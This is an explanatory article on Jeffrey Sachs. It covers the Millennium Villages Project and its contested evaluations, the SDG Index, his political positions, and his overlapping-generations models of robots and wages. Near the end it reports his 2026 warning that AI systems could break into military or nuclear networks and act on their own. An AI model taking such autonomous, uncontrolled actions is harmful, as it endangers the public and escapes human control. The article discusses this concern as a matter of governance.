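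Sachs led the Millennium Villages Project, which began in Sauri, Kenya, in 2004 and had 14 sites in ten African countries by the end of 2006. Its staff subsidized fertilizer and better seed, built schools and clinics, trained health workers, handed out bed nets, and put in wells, roads and power lines. The original aim was to reach the MDGs in five years, and in a 2007 document the staff wrote that people in the poorest parts of rural Africa "can lift themselves out of extreme poverty in five years' time". The staff later extended the project to ten years.

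Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, added up all spending at the ten main sites, including spending by governments, other donors and the villagers. The total came to $132 per person a year in the first half of the project, of which the project paid $66. In the second half, after donations fell, the total was $109 and the project's share was $25. These figures leave out the salaries and overheads of staff in New York and elsewhere off site.

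The project had no randomized control group, which is a set of villages left out by lottery to show what would have happened without the project. *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. Earlier studies had shown that the separate measures worked, and the project could not afford to survey villages it wasn't helping. The first reason is weak, because although trials had shown that bed nets prevent malaria, nobody had shown that nets, fertilizer and clinics together would start lasting growth. Gelman and colleagues, who include Sachs, now accept that leaving out a control group was a shortcoming.

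When the project published results in June 2010, its staff listed 18 changes at five sites as "impacts", including a rise in mobile phone ownership. Michael Clemens of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, and Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank pointed out that phones had spread just as fast in places outside the project. *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2010) compared sites in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria with the regions around them. They later wrote in *The New Transparency in Development Economics* (2013) that the project's effect was, on average, about half of what its staff had reported. They did not consider their own comparison rigorous either, because the project had chosen its sites subjectively and collected no early data elsewhere.

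The project's staff objected that neighbouring villages were also getting nets and fertilizer from other programmes. This is a fair point about whether such measures work, but it doesn't support the project's claims about its own impact, since donors wanted to know what their money had added.

A worse mistake followed in May 2012, when Pronyk, Sachs and others wrote in the medical journal the Lancet that deaths of children under five were falling by 7.8 percent a year at the sites, three times the 2.6 percent in rural areas of the same countries. Demombynes and Prydz, in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, found two errors:

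- The "before" figure covered the five years before the project and the "after" figure its first three years. The midpoints of those periods are four years apart, but the authors had divided by three. The correct rate was 5.9 percent a year.
- The 2.6 percent came mostly from years before the project, when child deaths were falling more slowly. The latest national figures showed a decline of 6.4 percent a year.

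The authors withdrew the claim but not the whole paper, and Sachs agreed that the comparison should have covered the same years. Even with the corrected numbers, the project may have saved children, because deaths in such poor villages might have fallen more slowly without it.

The final evaluation, by Mitchell and colleagues, was much better designed. In 2015 they picked comparison villages, usually five per country, that had resembled the project villages before the project started, and they settled on their method before collecting the data. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes and significantly worse on none.

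| Average across ten sites, 2015 | Project villages | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| People living on less than $1.25 a day | 60% | 60% |
| Farming households using mineral fertilizer | 66% | 33% |
| Births attended by skilled staff | 91% | 69% |
| Children under five testing positive for malaria | 19% | 34% |
| Children under five with stunted growth | 26% | 30% |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 62 | 85 |

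The Millennium Villages Project met 10 of its 31 targets and missed 16, and the other five were too close to call. Eran Bendavid, a Stanford researcher who was not involved, saw the clearest benefit in mothers' health, according to Stanford Medicine's *A look at the Millennium Villages Project* (2018).

There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Sachs co-wrote the paper. The three sites with the largest gains, in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, were the three where the team had no earlier survey data on health and wealth to help it choose similar villages for comparison. Several of the 40 outcomes, such as owning a bed net, mainly measure whether the project delivered what it paid for. But the malaria results come from blood tests, and a gap of 15 percentage points among young children is hard to explain by poorly matched villages.

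The British government put £11 million into a new site in northern Ghana from 2012 to 2016 as a separate test of the project. Evaluators surveyed 35 project villages and 68 others before the work began and again each year. Itad's *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* (2018) reports a significant effect on 7 of 28 MDG indicators. Incomes rose, but people did not consume more, and the evaluators found no sign that anyone had escaped a poverty trap. More children went to school, but they did not learn much more. The evidence on nutrition is unsettled. Itad reported less stunting, but *Aiming high and falling low* (Masset, García-Hombrados and Acharya, 2020) lists undernutrition among the problems that the project did not change.

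The Ghana site cost $88 per person a year, nearly a third of it for management. Itad judged that other programmes could have achieved the same gains for less. Even if management costs had been halved, the income gains would barely have justified the expense, and the health and education gains would not have. The project itself spent about $455 per person at the ten main sites over the decade, or $2,700 for a family of six. Clemens, writing for the Center for Global Development, thought other uses of the money would have done far more good. Sachs dismissed the controversy as "armchair criticism".

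Gelman and colleagues correctly replied that a single site gives very uncertain estimates and that the Ghana project ended too early, since its staff spent the first two or three years building clinics and hiring people. They also argued that the villages had tested only whether such a package was feasible, not the big push. That argument is harder to accept after the promise of 2007, although no village can build the ports and highways in Sachs's theory.

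The results from the villages support Sachs's argument about health much better than his argument about poverty. Spending on clinics, bed nets and skilled midwives improved health, as he had predicted. But after ten years the share of people in extreme poverty was the same as in the comparison villages, give or take 4 percentage points. Households did own more assets, which may be an early sign of saving. Sachs had proposed temporary aid, but donors will have to keep paying if growth does not replace it.

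### SDSN and the SDG Index

The MDGs expired in 2015, and UN members replaced them with 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) for 2030, which also apply to rich countries and add aims such as cutting emissions and protecting the oceans. By then Sachs had a new organization, the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), which started in 2012 under the auspices of the Secretary-General. Its members, mainly universities and research institutes grouped in national and regional networks, teach, advise governments and publish data on the goals.

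Sachs was still president of SDSN when it published its annual report in June 2026. He is also a University Professor at Columbia, where he directs the Center for Sustainable Development, and one of Guterres's public advocates for the SDGs. He no longer runs the Earth Institute or serves as special adviser.

SDSN's best-known product is the SDG Index, which it has published since 2016. *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a country's score, from 0 to 100, as how far it has come, in percent, toward the best possible performance. For each indicator, researchers set a worst value at 0 and a target at 100. If the worst value for access to electricity is 10 percent of the population and the target is 100 percent, a country with 55 percent scores 50. They average the indicators within each goal and then average the 17 goals, weighting each goal equally.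 Countries missing too much data are not ranked. To track progress over time, the 2026 edition uses a smaller set of 17 headline indicators, according to IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds*.

The European Commission's research centre audited the method in 2019, as SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) notes. An audit can check the arithmetic, but the choice of equal weights is a value judgement. Equal weights let good schools and hospitals offset high emissions, which helps rich countries. Finland ranked first in 2026, followed by Sweden and Denmark, although all three still do poorly on consumption, climate and wildlife. Chad, the Central African Republic and South Sudan ranked lowest, which Global Issues' *The World Knows What Must Be Done* (2026) links to war and insecurity.

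SDSN's *Now available* (2026) projects that the world will meet only 16 percent of the targets by 2030. Access to electricity and the internet is improving and HIV infections are falling, but sustainable farming, obesity and press freedom are among the measures furthest from their targets. East and South Asia have improved fastest since 2015, with India rising 18 places and China 14.

SDSN also ranks countries by their support for the UN, and put Barbados first and the United States last. The American government withdrew from more than 60 international organizations in January 2026 and formally opposes the SDGs. But the ranking partly rewards voting with the majority in the General Assembly, so a government can lose points for disagreeing. The report's remedies include new global taxes to pay for shared needs, a larger version of the appeal to rich countries that Sachs has made since the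 1980s.

### COVID-19, Ukraine and China

Sachs's other public positions have cost him some of his standing among economists and scientists. He chaired the COVID-19 Commission that the Lancet set up in 2020, and dissolved its task force on the origin of the virus because several members had ties to an organization that had worked with a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2022 he said he was fairly convinced that the virus came out of American laboratory research. The commission's final report treated both a natural and a laboratory origin as possible. Many virologists accused him of using the commission's authority to support speculation, while supporters credited him with taking conflicts of interest seriously. On Ukraine, he argues that NATO's expansion provoked Russia's invasion and that negotiations could have prevented it. Several hundred economists signed an open letter in 2023 accusing him of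 repeating Russian claims and ignoring what Ukrainians want. His defenders answer that explaining a war does not excuse it, and that American diplomats had themselves warned against expansion. He also favours closer relations with China and objects to calling its treatment of the Uyghurs "genocide", which critics say plays down persecution. Sachs has acknowledged credible charges of abuse but disputes whether they meet the legal definition of genocide.

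## Automation and AI in his economic writing

In his work on aid, Sachs asked rich countries to pay for investment in poor ones. From 2012, he and several co-authors made a similar argument about generations. In their models, better machines can leave later generations worse off, and taxing the old to support the young could prevent this.

### Machines that make later generations poorer

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) suggested in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* that the Luddites' fear of machines might now be justified for unskilled workers. The Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century, and economists had long dismissed them because average wages rose along with productivity.

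Sachs and Kotlikoff used an overlapping-generations model, in which each generation works and saves when young, then lives on its savings while the next one works. The young start out unskilled and invest part of their wages in machines and in their own training, both of which pay off when they are old. Smarter machines do the work of the young but still need skilled people to run them, so the old gain and the young lose. The young then save less, and the next generation inherits fewer machines and skills. They call a technical advance that lowers people's wellbeing "immiserizing productivity".

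Whether the unskilled wage falls depends on how easily firms can replace one input with another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of an input leads firms to use about 2 percent less of it relative to the other. In the model, machines and unskilled workers together make an intermediate product, and skilled workers turn it into finished goods. Better machines lower the unskilled wage when

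ε(machines, unskilled labour) > ε(intermediate product, skilled labour) / θ

where ε is the elasticity between the two inputs in brackets and θ is skilled workers' share of income. If skilled workers receive 40 percent of income and the elasticity on the right is 1, the one on the left must exceed 2.5. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists often use because it is mathematically convenient, every elasticity is 1, so the wage cannot fall. Sachs and Kotlikoff thought this was one reason economists had been slow to take the Luddites seriously.

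Their numerical example takes the extreme case in which machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers. Machine efficiency unexpectedly rises tenfold in period 3 and stays there.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine efficiency | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
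| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Total output | 18.11 | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime utility of those young in this period | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

In the model, lifetime utility is the geometric mean of a person's consumption when young and when old. The paper's text sets *a*, the share of output that goes to machines and unskilled labour, at 0.5, but the numbers in its table fit 0.6, which leaves 40 percent for skilled workers.

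People who are young in period 2 do best because they earn the original wage of 5.10, and their machines and skills have become far more valuable by the time they are old. The next generation earns half as much, so it saves half as much. By period 5 the stock of machines and skills has fallen by 60 percent, and everyone born from period 4 on has a lifetime utility about 20 percent lower than before the invention.

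"Misery" is a strong word for this result, because total output settles a quarter higher than it started. Later generations consume about 60 percent less when young and about 60 percent more when old. They are worse off because the model weights proportional changes in consumption equally, so a 60 percent loss outweighs a 60 percent gain. The result also depends on skilled workers' share of income. If that share were below a third and the rest of the example stayed the same, later generations would gain, because the higher return on their savings would outweigh the lower wage.

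Sachs and Kotlikoff's remedy is an intergenerational transfer that taxes the old, or the capital they own, to fund grants to the young. In period 3 the government takes about a fifth of the machines into public ownership. It uses their earnings to replace them as they wear out and gives the rest to the young. The generation that pays the tax still reaches a utility of 10.48, and all later generations do better. The remedy looks especially good in this example because the machines have become so productive. The government's share earns enough in period 3 to pay each young worker more than the entire wage they would have earned before the invention.

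### When better robots help

*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) models firms that can make the same product either by combining workers with traditional machines or by using robots that need no workers. It leaves out skills. In this model, when robots improve, investors move savings from traditional machines into robots until both earn the same return. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce and earn less.

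A permanent improvement in robots makes later generations worse off if

ε / (1 − ε) > *s*

where ε now stands for capital's share of income in traditional production and *s* is the share of income that the young save. If capital's share is a third, the left side is one half, so later generations lose unless people save more than half of what they earn when young.

If robots become twice as productive and the capital share is a third, wages fall by 29 percent and the return on savings doubles. The combined effect is like losing 13 percent of lifetime consumption for people who save 30 percent of their income, and like gaining 7 percent for people who save 60 percent. Few people save that much over a working life, so a loss is more likely in this model. The same condition appears in the published version, *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (2018).

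The 2015 paper also has a two-sector model with a second good that robots cannot make, such as personal services or art. As long as robots and workers compete to make the first good, better robots usually do harm, as before. But once robots make all of it, further improvements can help. Retirees earn more on their investments and spend part of the money on services, which raises the price of services and can raise wages. If the young then save enough, the economy can grow without limit. Small advances in robotics can therefore hurt later generations even though large ones would help them. In one simulation with four successive improvements in robots, the first two lower wellbeing after a brief gain, the third makes good and bad times alternate, and the fourth starts permanent growth.

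For growth to continue indefinitely under the settings of the paper's main simulation, robot productivity would have to exceed about 7.6. The simulation raises it only from 1.25 to 2.

Even that smaller improvement cuts wages by about a fifth. To make up the loss, the government taxes retirees' capital income at about 70 percent and gives the proceeds to the young. Retirees still end up about 5 percent better off than before, because their investments earn much more. The tax does not discourage saving in the model, because people save the same share of their income whatever return they expect. Real investors facing a 70 percent tax might save less or move their money abroad, so a single country would struggle to copy the policy.

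### Why open-source mandates can backfire

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017), which they and Sachs first released in 2015, focuses on the people who write software. In their model, "high-tech" workers write code or provide services, while "low-tech" workers only provide services. Firms make goods by combining code with physical capital.

In one simulation, the share of code that is still useful a generation later rises from zero to 70 percent. Wages first rise by 11 percent, because programmers can sell code that will keep earning money. But as old code accumulates, firms need fewer programmers. People also buy code with savings that would otherwise have financed physical capital. In the long run, wages are 32 percent lower than at the start and national income is 13 percent lower. If people save a much larger share of their income, national income ends up 18 percent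 higher instead.

Making code free for everyone might seem an obvious remedy, since it would stop code from absorbing savings. To test it, Benzell and colleagues used a version of the model in which each firm pays a fixed cost to set up and starts with some free code. When programmers could sell their code for one firm at a time to use, their pay ended up 14 percent higher. When all code became free to every firm one generation after its creation, the result was very different:

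- Programmers could no longer sell the right to use their code in the future.
- Firms relied on free code and hired 30 percent fewer people to write more of it, and high-tech workers' pay fell by 25 percent.
- Lower pay meant less saving and less physical capital, and national income ended up 8 percent lower.

The best results came when every firm could use the same code but had to pay for it. Sharing code is therefore useful in the model, and the damage comes from leaving programmers unpaid. The model also assumes that existing code does not make new code easier to write, which leaves out a common argument for open source, that programmers can build on each other's work. The model identifies a real risk but is a poor guide to whether open-source rules would do more harm than good. *Robots Are Us* (2019), a later version, warns in its abstract about "limiting intellectual property rights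 or restricting labor supply".

The paper attracted headlines such as "how the robots will take your job and kill the economy", which Equitable Growth's *Is a line of code more like a factory or a painting?* quotes as examples of hysteria. Benzell and colleagues partly invited such headlines by asking in their abstract whether replacing workers could put the economy out of business and answering yes, "under the right conditions".

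### The IMF's alternative model

In Sachs's models, only the young save, and they save out of their wages, so lower wages automatically reduce investment. The economists Berg, Buffie and Zanna objected to this assumption in an IMF working paper, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018). They pointed out that most American wage earners live from one pay cheque to the next. In their model, workers save nothing and a separate group of capitalists does all the investing.

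Wages fall at first, but better robots also raise profits, so capitalists invest more in robots and in the buildings and equipment that robots and people use together. The extra buildings and equipment eventually raise the demand for human workers. In one scenario, robots become three times as productive and are fairly good substitutes for people. Wages stay below their starting level for about twenty years but end up 24 percent above it, while output rises by 71 percent. In other scenarios, the low-wage period lasts fifty years or more.

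Berg and colleagues reached pessimistic conclusions in "Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer is Yes)". In their twenty-year scenario, labour's share of income falls from 61 to 44 percent. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, wages fall and never recover. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' wages fall by 26 to 56 percent in the long run, while skilled wages rise by 56 to 157 percent.

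The two groups of economists therefore agree that automation can hurt workers for a generation or longer, and disagree mainly about whether it also shrinks the capital stock. Berg and colleagues have the more realistic account of who saves, at least for the United States. If wages recover because capitalists keep investing, as they argue, Sachs's remedy of a 70 percent tax on capital income could delay the recovery, although the government could offset this by investing some of the revenue itself, as in the 2012 paper.

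### Young workers and labour's share of income

Sachs and Kotlikoff supported their argument with American income figures. Men aged 45 to 54 earned 4 percent more than men aged 25 to 34 in 1950, 11 percent more in 1970 and 41 percent more in 2011. The gap among women grew much less and narrowed slightly after 1970. They acknowledged that competition from low-wage countries was also a factor.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) provide better evidence in *Robots and Jobs* that machines can lower wages. They compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, using the spread of robots through European industries to separate advances in robotics from trends specific to the United States. They estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. This supports the first step in Sachs's argument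 only for factory robots, and it does not show that later generations inherit less capital.

In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues studied American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. This resembles the 2012 model, in which experience protects workers from machines. But the young workers were losing jobs more than pay, whereas in Sachs's models everyone has a job and wages adjust. Other economists found little sign that year that AI was affecting the labour market as a whole. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 73 percent of American adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61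 percent two years earlier.

Labour's share of income has fallen, as the models predict. In the Boston Globe column *Smart machines and the future of jobs*, Sachs (2016) cited a decline in the United States from about 68 percent of national income in 1947 to 60 percent in 2013. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, the share was about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation is only one possible cause. Benzell and colleagues mention economists who blame rising property values or the market power of large firms.

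A falling labour share also fits the IMF model, so it cannot settle the disagreement. Physical capital per worker is a better test, because only Sachs's models predict that it will fall. Benzell and colleagues noted that it fell by about 0.5 percent a year between 2011 and 2015, after decades of growth. But employment was recovering from a deep recession in those years, and rising employment lowers capital per worker whatever happens to technology.

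### From jobs to governance

In the Globe column, Sachs drew a political programme from the models. He wanted to tax rich older shareholders and spend the money on young workers, through lower payroll taxes, free university tuition, larger tax credits for low-wage workers, or a "reverse" Social Security system in which the old pay the young. He also mentioned a grant of capital to every newborn, so that each child would in effect own a robot. His statement that smart machines "could" start a downward spiral is a fair summary of the models, but he did not mention that the result depends on how much people save.

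Other parts of the column do not come from the models. Sachs recommended German-style apprenticeships, lifelong training, and health benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. These may be good ideas, but *Robots Are Us* gives little reason to expect much from training, since turning low-skilled workers into high-skilled ones has less effect in that model than one might think. He also warned that people could end up working for the machines and "the few who control their operating systems". By 2026 he was giving the question of control more prominence in his public remarks. His economic models can't support or refute what he now says about it, because they don't include wars, hackers or rival governments.

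On July 17, 2026, CGTN Europe, part of China's state broadcaster, published a clip of Sachs. According to the summary of CGTN Europe's *Jeffrey Sachs* (2026), he discussed AI as the defining general-purpose technology of the age, with China and the United States as the leading powers. A general-purpose technology changes most industries, as electricity did. The clip's title describes China as offering "a global vision for AI governance", though the phrase may be the broadcaster's rather than Sachs's.

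Sachs had praised Chinese proposals before. In a speech, he welcomed China's Global Governance Initiative, a plan for international cooperation in general, and called on the major powers to work together again, according to *Initiative hailed as pathway to revitalizing multilateralism* (Zhao, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

China's main proposal on AI is a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the day before CGTN published the clip, according to the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026). One of its aims is to make AI more widely accessible, which fits Sachs's long-standing concern with poor countries. But its 29 founding members come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States is not among them. Without one of the two leading powers, the organization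 can help spread the technology, but it cannot set rules for all of the most advanced systems. Fauchet argues that rules that only some countries follow would be symbolic at best, and that governments still have to decide who would check compliance.

In September 2026 Sachs gave an interview to Vesti, a news service of the Russian state broadcaster VGTRK. Telyashev (2026) quotes him in Russian as saying that society can no longer unplug itself, because armies, communications and nuclear weapons are all online. Sachs said that AI could break into these systems and do enormous damage, and that the people who control the technology do not always care about the public good. He wanted a guarantee that nuclear weapons would never be connected to an AI system that might start acting on its own, and called this problem completely unsolved.

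Calling nuclear weapons "online" is an exaggeration, since governments generally keep launch systems separate from the public internet, but his underlying worry is common. Dumont (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, reports that Nobel laureates met in Rome that July for an assembly on AI and nuclear war and called for global safeguards. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a first step by agreeing that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify compliance, and Russia was not part of it.
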